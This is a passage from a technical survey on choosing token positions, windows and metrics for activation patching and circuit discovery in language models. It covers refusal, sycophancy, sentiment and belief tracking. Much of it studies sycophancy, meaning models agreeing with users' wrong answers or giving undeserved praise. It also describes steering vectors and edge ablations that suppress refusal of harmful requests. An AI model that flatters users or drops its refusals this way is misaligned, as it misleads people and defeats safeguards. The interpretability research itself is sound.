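| "that" against "baking" | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **Average** | **1.1** | **1.0** |

Edge A has six times the effect of edge B on the first token, so an analysis of that token alone would rank A well above B. On the two later tokens, B's average effect is 1.25 and A's is 0.15. The averages over all three tokens are nearly equal, so they don't show that the edges act at different points in the response.

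The ranking also depends on where the analyst stops scoring. A fourth position with the same scores as the third would lower A's average to 0.85 and leave B's at 1.0, putting B ahead. But the third position has little to do with refusal, since "I cannot help with baking" is as clear a refusal as "I cannot help with that". Without that position, A leads with an average of 1.6 to B's 1.0.

A patch's effect on the mean logit difference equals the mean of its effects at the individual positions. This average describes the patch's effect on the response as a whole, which may not explain what made the model refuse. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel in the average.

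Long responses create another problem, because they usually contain more scored positions. For the basic refusal vector in Llama 3.2 3B, Cheng and colleagues list these numbers:

| Forced text | Responses | Positions | Positions per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals of harmful requests | 83 | 592 | 7 |
| Steered compliance with harmful requests | 83 | 7,029 | 85 |
| Steered refusals of harmless requests | 97 | 1,051 | 11 |
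| Ordinary answers to harmless requests | 97 | 7,322 | 75 |

About 10% of the positions come from refusals. If every position counts equally, the resulting "refusal circuit" depends mostly on text in which the model complies. The share is about 42% in Gemma and 30% in Qwen, so a comparison between models could partly reflect how long their refusals are.

Averaging within each response first, and then across responses, would give short refusals the same weight as long answers. The analyst can also find a circuit for each dataset separately. Cheng and colleagues did this for Gemma and Llama, and found that most of the separate circuits were also faithful, and that some were more faithful than the combined one. So the imbalance may not have harmed their results much, but it could matter more where refusing and complying use different components.

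### How long the window should be

The influence of a prompt changes as the response grows. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, measured this in Qwen3-4B as it answered ambiguous factual questions. They used a transcoder to break the model's computation into features, then estimated the effect of each prompt feature $j$ on each generated token $t$:

$$A_{j \to t} = h_j \, \frac{\partial \tilde\ell_t}{\partial h_j}.$$

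Here $h_j$ is the feature's activation and $\tilde\ell_t$ is the token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. The total size of these attributions was greatest at the first one or two generated tokens and then declined gradually. At position 31, it was still more than half its peak.

In a separate calculation, Cho and colleagues measured the influence of the response so far as well as that of the prompt. The prompt dominated at first, but the two were about equal around position 25, and by position 30 the response accounted for about 55% of the total. Late tokens therefore depend heavily on what the model has already written, as well as on the prompt.

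The important features change too. Tokens close together in a response relied on similar prompt features, but the similarity faded with distance. After a gap of about 10 tokens, two tokens from one response shared no more of their top 100 features than tokens from different responses to the same prompt. By a second measure, the similarity fell to this baseline at about 13 tokens. An average over 30 tokens may therefore combine several fairly different patterns of important features.

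Cho and colleagues nevertheless favour averaging over the whole response. They chose the ten prompt features with the highest attribution and suppressed or amplified them. Features chosen using the full response shifted the logits most, from −0.093 when suppressed to 0.232 when amplified. Features chosen using only the first token, the last token or the first five tokens had smaller effects in the same direction.

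This test somewhat favours the full response, because the researchers also averaged the outcome over the response. It supports using a long window to influence the text as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about where to look for a decision. The experiment covered only five responses to each of 40 prompts.

Evidence from refusal favours shorter windows. Cheng and colleagues found that training their two additional steering vectors on the first 64 tokens worked much better than training them on all 512. They suggest this is because models usually express refusal early.

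They also checked whether the choice of scored positions affected the circuit. For this they replaced the logit difference with a comparison of whole next-token distributions:

$$m_i = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_i^{\text{unsteered}} \,\|\, P_i^{\text{patched}}\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_i^{\text{steered}} \,\|\, P_i^{\text{patched}}\big).$$

This metric rises as the patched prediction moves away from the unsteered one and towards the steered one. It can detect a shift in probability even where the top token stays the same, so it doesn't need the original mask. The researchers instead tried including only positions where steering changed the distribution by at least a set amount. For Gemma, the numbers were:

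| Rule for including a position | Positions scored |
|---|---|
| All positions | 153,896 |
| Preferred tokens differ (original method) | 40,473 |
| Divergence of at least 1 | 31,100 |
| Divergence of at least 5 | 2,423 |

A threshold of 1 gave slightly more faithful circuits. The strictest threshold, 5, kept under 2% of the positions, yet its circuits were only slightly less faithful. For steering, at least, the positions where the two runs differ sharply seem to contain most of the useful information.

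For a chat model that refuses straight away, it is reasonable to start by scoring the first token separately, then tokens 2 to 10, 11 to 20 and 21 to 30. If the same edges score highest in every block, a single average is enough. If the top edges change, the analyst should report the blocks separately. Cho and colleagues found that attributions stop resembling each other at a distance of about ten tokens, which is consistent with this block size, although their figure comes from one small model and a different task.

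A 30-token window will not suit every model, because some refusals begin late and training can extend safety behaviour well beyond the opening of the response. If resampling shows that the outcome is still undecided at token 50, the window has to reach that far. In a reasoning model, the window should start at the passage that determines the outcome or at the final response.

### Scoring whole sequences

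Another option is to compare two complete answers. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) does this for a model that reads values from bar charts, where many of the correct numbers contain several tokens. The score of an answer $a$ is its total log-probability under teacher forcing:

$$S_x(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}),$$

where $x$ stands for the chart and the question. The metric for patching is the score of the original chart's answer minus the score of an altered chart's answer. This takes the whole number into account, so the score still works when the two numbers share a first token.

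The same approach could compare a fixed refusal with a fixed compliant answer. A longer answer usually has a lower total, but this doesn't bias the patching result much, because the analyst compares the margin before and after the patch. The larger problem is that a refusal can be worded in thousands of ways, whereas a number has one correct form. A patch might make the model more likely to refuse while lowering the score of the one refusal being measured.

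Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares full distributions instead of two chosen answers. In *next-token patching*, the analyst forces an expected response $t^{*}$ and adds up the change in the model's predictions at each step:

$$m_{\text{next}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(t_i \mid x, t^{*}_{<i}) \,\big\|\, P^{\mathrm{do}}(t_i \mid x, t^{*}_{<i})\big).$$

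$P$ is the normal model and $P^{\mathrm{do}}$ the patched one. *Joint-token patching* compares the probabilities of all possible responses of length $n$:

$$m_{\text{joint}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(t_1 \dots t_n \mid x) \,\big\|\, P^{\mathrm{do}}(t_1 \dots t_n \mid x)\big).$$

Sun says the joint version better captures dependencies between tokens, but calculating it exactly takes too much computation because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Sun's arithmetic experiments use next-token patching.

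By the chain rule for this divergence, the joint version equals the next-token sum averaged over responses that the normal model would write. An analyst can therefore estimate it by sampling some of these responses, forcing each one and averaging the sums. Because the text always comes from the normal model, the result doesn't show what the patched model would write on its own.

Both versions also count changes unrelated to refusal, as the same divergence does at the last prompt token. Cheng and colleagues' distribution metric is more specific because it measures movement towards the steered prediction, not just movement away from the original.

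Sun also proposes *clean-to-clean patching* for open-ended responses, which have no obvious counterfactual. One run contains the prompt and the model's response, and the other replaces the response with padding tokens. Patching from the padded run identifies the components needed to reproduce the response. This requires no second prompt, but the components it identifies will include everything that supports grammar and subject matter. For refusal, a comparison with a compliant run is much more informative.

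### Patching at a decision inside a reasoning trace

When a response contains a clear decision, the analyst can score only the token where that decision is made. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) do this with logic puzzles in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. Their prompts list facts and rules such as "If L then J", and the model writes out each inference in a fixed format.

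To find the decisions, they forced correct reasoning traces through four models and looked for low-probability tokens. Most of the uncertainty was in choosing a premise, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule. The models were confident about nearly everything else, including punctuation and copying known facts.

They then built pairs of prompts with different correct choices at one of these points. The prompts and traces had equal lengths, so the two choices occupied the same position. In each run they made the model follow the matching trace up to the decision, then used the logit difference between the two choices as the metric. They discarded pairs in which changing the prompt barely affected the metric, because dividing by a tiny difference would produce very large scores.

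Nguyen and colleagues patched attention heads in two places. When they patched at the token just before the choice, they found heads that select a premise or a rule. When they patched at the altered facts or rules, they found heads that read those facts or rules, mostly in earlier layers. They used the same readout both times, so the patching position alone determined which kind of head they found.

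In Llama-3.1-8B, patching 30 of the 1,024 heads just before the choice of a premise or a rule restored nearly all of the logit difference for that choice. For the decision to stop adding premises, patching the same proportion of heads restored roughly 60 to 85% across the models tested. The reading heads usually restored much less, probably because several of them carry the same information. An analyst who patched only at the altered facts might wrongly conclude that no small circuit exists.

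These traces follow a much more rigid format than ordinary reasoning about a harmful request, so a low-probability token in them usually marks a real choice between premises or rules. In ordinary prose, it may reflect only a choice of wording, such as "help" or "assist". Filtering for low probability is therefore a low-compute way to find candidates, and resampling can show which of them change the outcome.

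In the invented padlock example, resampling traced the change to the sentence "They have probably just lost the key." The analyst could look for the first word where this sentence differs from one that leads to refusal, and patch at the position just before that word. This gives one readout position with a clear meaning, but finding it takes more work than averaging over a fixed window.

### When responses diverge

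Forcing the same text keeps two runs comparable, but it prevents a changed token from affecting the tokens after it. Suppose a patch changes the first word from "Here" to "I". In free generation, every later token would then follow "I". Under teacher forcing, later tokens still follow "Here", so their scores omit the effects of the new first word. Cho and colleagues' results suggest that the omitted effect grows as the response gets longer and the model relies more on its own text.

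The forced text can also produce the behaviour by itself. Once both models have received "I cannot", the unsteered model will often continue the refusal too, so the two agree and the mask removes the position. This may be why the refusals in Llama contribute so few scored positions. A circuit that scores low on later tokens may still be important for the refusal, because it may have produced the opening.

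Forcing both responses, as Cheng and colleagues do, shows more than forcing only one. As the unsteered model processes a compliant answer to a harmful request, it may keep assigning more probability to returning to refusal than to continuing the answer. When the forced text is a refusal, the choice between refusing and complying may already be settled. Scores from the two texts can therefore differ even with the same prompt and steering vector, so they are worth examining separately before averaging.

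Free generation includes the effects that forcing leaves out. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) patches in an activation from a chain of thought, measures how much the probability of the original answer falls, and then classifies the text that the model freely generates. The classification can show whether a patch with a large effect on one token produced a new answer or only nonsense.

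It makes sense to search for edges using forced text, which is fast and provides gradients, and then let the altered model generate freely. Faithfulness of 0.85 on a forced response doesn't guarantee that a model restricted to the circuit would generate that response, because one unusual early token could lead to a different one.

### Later tokens that measure fluency or copying

As a response goes on, more of its tokens depend on grammar, formatting and the subject of the request. If a steered model writes "phishing" where the unsteered one would write "fraudulent", that position passes the mask and is included in the average. The edges responsible for the difference may only affect which near-synonym the model writes.

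Cho and colleagues sampled 500 answers to a question about who sang a certain song and grouped them by meaning and average attribution. At the coarsest setting, the three groups differed mainly in format, such as whether the song title was in bold or the answer listed the members of a band, while the singers named varied widely within each group. This suggests that an average over a response can reflect the model's style more than its answer, although the result comes from a single question and the grouping used meaning as well as attribution.

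Nguyen and colleagues offer causal evidence that a model can keep copying and formatting text correctly after its reasoning fails. When they disabled the heads behind all three kinds of decision, the models' reasoning collapsed. In one example, phi-4 still produced a trace in the correct format and copied each new conclusion into its list of facts, even though the conclusions were wrong. Scoring every token of such a trace would mix the heads used for reasoning with those used for copying and formatting.

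The simplest precaution is to read the scored positions. An analyst can print the preferred tokens from both runs for a few dozen responses and mark the pairs that relate to refusal, such as "cannot" against "can". If the top edges change when the analyst leaves out the other pairs, the original average also included differences unrelated to refusal.

A control vector can help when there are too many positions to read. The analyst steers the model towards a different property, such as a more formal style, and repeats the analysis. Edges that score highly for both formality and refusal probably contribute to word choice in general. They may still be necessary for a fluent refusal, but they explain little about why the model refused.

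## Sycophancy, sentiment and belief

Refusal is in some ways convenient to study because the request usually determines it, it shows in the first few words of the response, and the chat template puts the same few tokens between the request and the response. Sycophancy may instead depend on a single remark in the middle of a conversation, a tone has to last for the whole response, and a belief may never appear in the text. For these behaviours, the last prompt token and the template region are only a first guess at which positions to analyse.

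### Refusal and sycophancy in the same model

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* studies both behaviours in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It starts with a direction for each behaviour and splits the model at the layer the direction comes from. A *reconstruction circuit* consists of edges before that layer that produce the residual stream's projection onto the direction. A *transmission circuit* consists of later edges that carry a change in that projection to the output. The split matters because steering can change a behaviour through components that the model doesn't normally use for it.

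The refusal direction is the usual difference between harmful and harmless prompts, at layer 15. For sycophancy, the study asked the same questions with an instruction to be sycophantic and with an instruction not to be. It extracted a *prompt-side direction* from the last prompt token at layer 15 and a *response-average direction* from the generated tokens at layer 20:

$$r_{\text{prompt}} = \mathbb{E}\big[h_T^{+}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h_T^{-}\big], \qquad r_{\text{response}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_{T+t}^{+}\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_{T+t}^{-}\Big].$$

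Here $h$ is the residual stream, $T$ is the last prompt token and $n$ is the length of the response. The signs $+$ and $-$ stand for the two instructions. At position $T$ the model has not written anything yet, so the prompt-side direction can reflect only the instruction and what the model has computed from it. The response-average direction can also reflect the wording of the responses, such as frequent praise.

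The circuits use these positions:

| Circuit | Intervention | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, refusal | remove the direction at every layer and position | the direction's value at layer 15, summed over all prompt tokens |
| Reconstruction, sycophancy, prompt side | replace the direction's value with that from the non-sycophantic run | the value at layer 15, over all prompt tokens |
| Reconstruction, sycophancy, response side | the same, at response tokens | the value at layer 20, over the generated tokens |
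| Transmission, both behaviours | steer at every prompt and response position | response tokens on which the steered and unsteered runs disagree |

For refusal, a connected circuit of only 699 of the 260,956 candidate edges recovered 98.8% of the direction's value on 64 held-out prompts. In a connected circuit, every edge lies on a complete path from the input to the target.

The study also tested whether this value matters for refusal. Disabling the 3,000 highest-scoring edges lowered the log-odds of a refusal opening from 4.94 to −9.73, while disabling random edges barely changed them. Restoring only the direction's value at layer 15, which is one number per prompt token, brought the log-odds back to 4.10, reversing 94% of the drop.

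The transmission circuit for refusal has 8,000 edges, about 4% of the candidates. Full steering reduced refusals from 98% to 3%. Steering only through the circuit reduced them to 9%. Steering had no effect when the circuit was blocked.

Searching in two stages also worked better than searching from input to output at once. A two-stage circuit of 10,699 edges had a faithfulness of 85.6%, compared with 71.1% for a direct circuit of the same size. In free generation, the model refused 91% of harmful prompts with only the two-stage circuit intact and 52% with only the direct one. A connected direct circuit needed 21,605 edges to match the two-stage circuit's faithfulness.

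Reconstructing sycophancy took many more edges:

| Reconstruction target | Connected edges | Share of candidates | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, prompt tokens | 699 | 0.3% | 98.8% |
| Sycophancy, prompt tokens | 3,403 | 1.3% | 82.0% |
| Sycophancy, prompt tokens | 16,451 | 6.3% | 101.3% |
| Sycophancy, response tokens | 14,656 | 3.1% | 77.1% |

The study requires a faithfulness of 85%. Sycophancy reached this with 16,451 edges on the prompt side, but did not reach it at any size tested on the response side. Comparing 16,451 with the 699 prompt-side edges for refusal overstates the gap, because sycophancy was already within three points of the criterion at 3,403 edges. The interventions also differ, since the refusal circuit has to repair the removal of a direction and the sycophancy circuit has to repair a swap between two instructions. The paper warns against comparing edge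 counts across unmatched targets.

Sycophancy, too, looks compact when circuits don't have to be connected. The 3,000 highest-scoring edges recovered 103% of the prompt-side value and 98% of the response-side value. But many of these edges were right next to the target, and the set contained no complete path from the input, so it doesn't show how the signal reaches the target.

For both behaviours, a small circuit transmitted the effect of steering. Steering with the response-average direction lowered the model's average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, and steering through a circuit of only 2,998 edges lowered it to 39.4. A small circuit for transmitting steering doesn't imply that the behaviour itself has a small circuit.

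A further experiment shows how much of ordinary sycophancy the response-average direction accounts for. The study stored a sycophantic answer $a^{\text{syc}}$ and a normal answer $a^{\text{norm}}$ to each question $q$, and measured the model's preference under instruction $c$ with teacher forcing:

$$M(c) = \operatorname{mean}_t \log p\big(a_t^{\text{syc}} \mid c, q, a_{<t}^{\text{syc}}\big) - \operatorname{mean}_t \log p\big(a_t^{\text{norm}} \mid c, q, a_{<t}^{\text{norm}}\big).$$

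Taking means rather than sums corrects for answer length. The study then replaced activations at the response tokens of the sycophantic run with those from the non-sycophantic run. Replacing only the direction's value removed 29.7% of the difference between the two instructions. Replacing everything except that value removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole residual stream removed 80.8%. The remaining fifth probably comes from the prompt, because patching only the response tokens still lets layers after 20 attend to prompt tokens that carry the sycophantic instruction.

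#### Prompt and response interventions

On 300 held-out questions, intervening on the prompt-side direction closed 54.5% of the gap in sycophancy between the two instructions. Intervening on the response-average direction closed 21.0%, and intervening on both closed 74.9%. This is nearly the sum of the separate effects, so each intervention seems to contribute something the other doesn't.

The two interventions differ in more than their timing, so comparing them does not show that sycophancy is mostly determined before the response begins. They use different directions, layers and forms of intervention, and cover different numbers of tokens. The response intervention also starts only after the model has predicted its first token. A test of timing would apply the same vector, at the same layer and strength, to the prompt tokens in one run and the response tokens in another. Even then, the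 prompt intervention would keep affecting the response through attention.

In this study, the prompt explicitly instructs the model to be sycophantic, so intervening on the prompt can weaken that instruction directly. When a user only hints at the answer they want, less of the effect may be present at the prompt.

The paper lists several other limits. It covers one model, and EAP-IG returns one high-scoring circuit, which need not be the only one. The refusal reconstruction circuit may not show how the direction forms from a harmful request. The study used only eight questions to check how the small connected sycophancy circuits affect behaviour, and one language model did all the sycophancy scoring.

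### Agreeing with a wrong answer

Sycophancy is easier to measure when the user gives a wrong answer to a factual question, because the analyst can have the model reply with a single token. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice science questions that the model normally answers correctly. In one version of each prompt, the user adds a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". Every prompt ends with the start of a response, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token has to be a letter. The final bracket is therefore a clear readout position, much like the final "to" in the "Mary" and "John" task.

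The researchers copied the residual stream at this last token from the run without an opinion into the run with one. In Llama-3.1-8B, this began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. As a control, they patched into a prompt with no opinion and with two answer labels swapped. The patch had almost no effect until layer 17, where it suddenly worked. The last token therefore contains the user's opinion several layers before it contains an answer. Without the control, the effect at layer 12 might have looked like the start of answer selection.

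A small set of attention heads before layer 17 carries the opinion to the last token. Disabling these heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and left accuracy on ordinary questions nearly unchanged. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

One possible objection is that the response repeats the user's wording, so the heads might simply copy the letter that followed the same phrase earlier. Chen and colleagues tested this by having the user describe the wrong answer without using any of its words. They compared the effects of the early heads in this format and three others with those in the original format:

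| How the user expresses the opinion | Correlation with the original format | Heads shared among the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Names the answer, no letter labels | 0.85 | 8 |
| Objects to the model's first answer and names another | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes the answer in other words | 0.86 | 8 |
| Asks "Are you sure?" without naming an answer | 0.27 | 4 |

The first three rows make simple copying unlikely. The last row shows that changing the prompt can change the circuit even when the readout is still the model's answer. When the user only expresses doubt, some of the important heads contain information about the model's original answer and seem to suppress it.

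In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied this second form in two small models. The heads most associated with giving in attended strongly to the user's expression of doubt, which comes just before the response, so those tokens are a natural place to intervene on this kind of sycophancy.

Their results also show the risk of choosing where to intervene by probe accuracy. A linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma-3 4B detected sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy at layer 15. But steering the residual stream only raised the model's accuracy after the user's challenge from 42.6% to 46.9%, while steering selected attention heads raised it to 53.6%. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports a similar mismatch across three forms of sycophancy. A form could be easy to read or steer in a small part of the activation space even though the computation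 behind it was spread over heads shared by all three.

#### Sycophancy in reasoning models

In a reasoning model, the user's opinion may not settle the answer until the model has written part of its reasoning. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, sampled 20 continuations after each sentence of the reasoning traces. A sentence counted as an *anchor* if it changed the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points. In the Llama-based DeepSeek model, anchors leading to the user's wrong answer were most common 5 to 15% of the way through the trace.

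Duszenko also trained probes to distinguish these anchors from others. Across four models, the probes were 55 to 68% accurate using only the last prompt token, where chance is 50%, and 73 to 78% accurate at the end of the anchor. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt doesn't determine it.

This conclusion best fits the Llama-based model, where the probe's accuracy rose from 55.1% to 72.9%. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy was already 68.3% at the last prompt token and rose only to 76.8%, so the probe had about two-thirds of its final advantage over chance before generation began.

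The study found 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 traces, most of which contained none, so the traces with anchors must average around ten. Each anchor should lower the share of correct answers by at least half, which can't happen ten times in one trace unless the share keeps recovering between anchors. The anchors' early position is a useful clue, but an analyst should therefore plot the resampling curve for individual traces before relying on that position to choose a readout point.

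### Sentiment at punctuation

Studies of sentiment gave an early reason to examine token positions other than the words that express it. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that information about sentiment collects at commas, full stops and some nouns, which have no positive or negative meaning of their own. They called this the *summarization motif*.

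One study of GPT-2 small used short film reviews that ended "This movie is", with "great" or "terrible" as possible next words. Some attention heads at the final token attended directly to the review's adjective and verb. Other heads copied the sentiment to the word "movie", and later heads read it from there.

The clearer test used Pythia 2.8B, another small model without chat training. In each story, one character loves parties and another hates them, and the model must predict whether one of the two feels excited or nervous about an invitation. The researchers took phrases such as "John hates parties," and patched the values that attention heads read from them to those of the opposite phrases. They kept the attention patterns fixed so that attention could not shift away from the patched tokens.

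| Patched positions | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| Phrase only, comma kept as it was | −38% |
| Comma only | −37% |

The comma alone mattered as much as all the words before it. When the phrase ended in a full stop, patching the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrase. Inserting irrelevant text between the phrase and the question raised this ratio to 0.63 at 10 tokens, 0.92 at 18 and 1.15 at 22. Tests on a short template may therefore underestimate how much punctuation matters in a longer prompt.

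Tigges and colleagues also tested real film reviews, using only those the model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy by 38 points, and removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18. They conclude that nearly half of the direction's effect passes through commas. Measured by logit difference, however, the reductions were 71% and 18%, which makes the commas' share about a quarter.

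#### Does this hold in other models?

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in logical reasoning. They trained GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on prompts such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set the activations at full stops and question marks to zero, or set all the others to zero. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

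Part of the GPT-2 result may have little to do with summarising. The question mark is the last token of the example prompt, where a model would normally produce its answer. Keeping only that token in the last layers should work however the model handles punctuation, for the same reason that patching the last prompt token in late layers always works.

The test at the first full stop avoids this problem because the full stop is far from the readout. The researchers replaced the full stop's activation with one from another prompt and checked whether the model answered as if given the other sentence. The effect peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2 and DeepSeek but was negligible in Gemma.

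Tigges and colleagues suggested that summarising at punctuation might become more important as models handled longer texts. However, Chauhan and colleagues found the least summarising at punctuation in Gemma, which had the longest context window of their three models. The models differ in many other ways, and Chauhan and colleagues used a logic puzzle rather than a sentiment task. Even so, their result is a reason to test punctuation positions in each model rather than rely on them.

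#### The tone of the model's own response

These experiments measure how a model detects sentiment in text it did not write. Maintaining a tone while generating text is a different behaviour, and the evidence suggests analysing it at the end of the prompt.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tracked representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the response, including one from an excited user who had put all their savings into a cryptocurrency. They measured the representations at the full stop near the end of the message, at the colon after "Assistant" (the last prompt token), and across the first 20 tokens of the response.

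The values at the colon predicted those in the response with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the values at the full stop. The values at the two positions had a correlation of only 0.11 with each other, so the full stop mainly reflects the user's emotion and the colon mainly reflects the emotion of the coming response. The full stop would have been a poor choice for studying the model's tone. However, the sample was only eight prompts, and these results are only correlations.

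The researchers found no position-independent signal for a speaker's emotional state. At each token, the representation reflected the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase. A low value for an emotion in the middle of a response therefore doesn't show that the model can no longer access it, because attention can retrieve it from an earlier token when it becomes relevant.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, tested the end of the prompt causally in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. They added emotion directions at the last token of the user's input, in layers 11 to 20. The input described a neutral situation and contained no instruction about emotion. The generated text expressed the intended emotion in 91% of cases. A strong intervention at this position is therefore enough to set the tone of a response, but the experiment does not show whether the model normally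 sets its tone there.

### A model's own judgement of truth

"Belief" can refer to whether the model represents a statement as true, or to its representation of a story character's beliefs. Analysts need to distinguish the two, because a model can correctly describe a character as believing something false.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) looked for the model's own judgement in prompts that end with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the sentence true. Patching between the two versions affected the answer at three groups of positions. At the city's name, the patch probably just replaces one city with another. At the end of the prompt, the activations already favour the word "true" or "false". The third group is the statement's last word and the full stop after it, where the paper suggests the model represents the truth of the whole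 statement. These are the first positions where the model has read both the city and the country, and the paper links them to the summarising that Tigges and colleagues found.

When the model writes the statement itself, the best position may vary from answer to answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) trained probes at the token just before the exact answer, the last token of the answer and the final token. It distinguishes answers whose truth signal depends on the question from those whose signal depends on the generated text. When the model was given only the answer, the signal changed substantially for the question-dependent group and stayed stable for the other. A signal that depends on the answer's own words can't exist before the model has written them, so a probe at the last prompt token would miss it.

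Sycophancy may involve this judgement too. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) patched attention heads one at a time in models of up to 8 billion parameters, first for sycophancy and then for lying on different material. The heads' effects on the two tasks correlated at 0.49 to 0.93, depending on the model, which the paper presents as evidence of a shared circuit. The paper compared correct with incorrect opinions, and Chen and colleagues argue that this is more likely to pick out heads that track truth than heads that carry the user's opinion. They compared a wrong opinion with no opinion, so the two studies may have found different parts of the same process.

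### What a character believes

The most detailed account of character beliefs is *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025). Its main model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Each prompt contains a story in which two characters fill two containers with different drinks, followed by a question about what one character believes a container holds.

The researchers chose tokens that supply something the answer needs. These are the names of the character, object and drink in the story, their mentions in the question, and the final colon, where the model predicts the answer. Patching at these positions revealed a process they call a *lookback*. The model stores a piece of information at an earlier token, together with a kind of address. A later token receives a matching pointer, and attention uses the match to fetch the information.

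Suppose that Bob pours beer, then Carla pours coffee, and the question is about Carla's drink. The process runs roughly as follows:

| Layers | Position | What the position contains |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | character and object names | whether each was mentioned first or second |
| 33–38 | the drinks | which character and object go with each drink |
| 34–52 | final colon | a pointer to the second drink |
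| after 56 | final colon | the word "coffee" |

The evidence for the pointer comes from a second story, in which Carla comes first and pours tea. The researchers copied the activation at the final colon from this story into the original one. If that activation encoded the word "tea", the model should answer "tea", and it did when they patched after layer 56. But when they patched between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong in both stories. The patch had transferred a pointer to the first drink, which was beer in the original story. A metric that compared only "coffee" with "tea" would have been misleading here.

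The researchers then added a sentence saying whether one character could see the other's actions. They patched this sentence as a region because it is the only source of that information. Patching it at layers 10 to 23 changed the answer. Patching the question and the tokens after it changed the answer only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, patching either region alone had no effect, because it left the address and the pointer mismatched. Patching both together changed the answer from layer 10 onwards.

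The two regions here hold parts that have to match, whereas for refusal a joint effect like this can mean that several regions hold copies of the same signal.

These stories follow a strict template, and each experiment used 80 cases that the model answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues found similar results in two other models and on another set of stories. However, the mechanism may not be specific to belief. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) compared belief questions with matching questions about photographs and program code. It measured which parts of the prompt the relevant heads attended to from the final token, and concluded that the mechanisms are domain-general. Before calling a circuit a "belief circuit", an analyst should therefore run a control in which something other than a mind holds the outdated information.

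### Finding candidate positions for a new behaviour

These studies suggest a way to shortlist positions before running any patches. For example, a user might write, "Here is my business plan. I've put all my savings into it, and I'm sure it will work. What do you think?" The behaviour of interest is undeserved praise.

| Candidate | In this example | What might be there |
|---|---|---|
| Where the evidence ends | "plan" for the document, "work" for the user's hopes | the quality of the plan, the opinion the user wants to hear |
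| Where the text is summarised | the comma after "it", the full stops, the question mark | the meaning of a clause or sentence |
| Where the response begins | the template tokens, including the last prompt token | the kind of response the model is about to give |
| The response itself | the token before the first verdict, such as "strong" or "risky" | the choice between praise and criticism |

The end of the evidence is the natural starting point, because the causal mask prevents any earlier position from containing all of it. If the behaviour depends on evidence in two places, as it does here, each place needs its own candidate position, and the analyst should also patch the two positions together. If the plan follows the first sentence, its evidence ends at the plan's last token. Changing the user's hopes while keeping the plan fixed would separate sycophancy from an honest opinion of the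 plan.

Punctuation is worth including among the candidate positions mainly when the evidence is far from the response. To test it, the analyst can patch the activations at the words while holding those at the punctuation fixed, then do the reverse, as Tigges and colleagues did. Otherwise, patching the words in an early layer would also change later activations at the punctuation.

Because chat templates differ, the analyst has to locate the start of the response separately for each model. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the best position for extracting a vector can change too. If the analyst supplies the first words of the response, as Chen and colleagues did, the readout moves to the end of those words. The template tokens are still worth patching, but they no longer include the position that predicts the answer.

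The verdict may come late in the response, after an opening such as "Thanks for sharing this" that could lead to either praise or criticism. Resampling the response from different token positions can show where praise becomes likely, and therefore which position to read out from.

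## Pooling scores across positions and what it hides

A shortlist of positions is of little use if the circuit search then merges them. EAP and EAP-IG can compute a contribution for each edge at every token, but analysts usually add these contributions together and keep only the total:

$$\mathrm{score}(u,v)=\sum_{j}s_j(u,v),$$

where $s_j(u,v)$ is the contribution at position $j$. Each edge is then in the circuit at every position or at none.

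Pooling scores across positions by default is also a choice about position, because it treats the edge from an attention head to an MLP as one object, whether the edge acts at the word "explosives", at the end-of-turn marker or at the last prompt token. Researchers pool mostly because requests differ in length and totals are easy to average across them. Some earlier automatic methods could separate positions, but Haklay and colleagues note that researchers had tried them only in narrow or heavily templated settings.

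### How a total can mislead

Haklay and colleagues identify two errors caused by pooling scores across positions. In *cancellation*, an edge raises the metric at one position and lowers it at another, so its total score is close to zero and the search misses it. In *overestimation*, an edge with small effects at many positions outranks an edge with one large effect.

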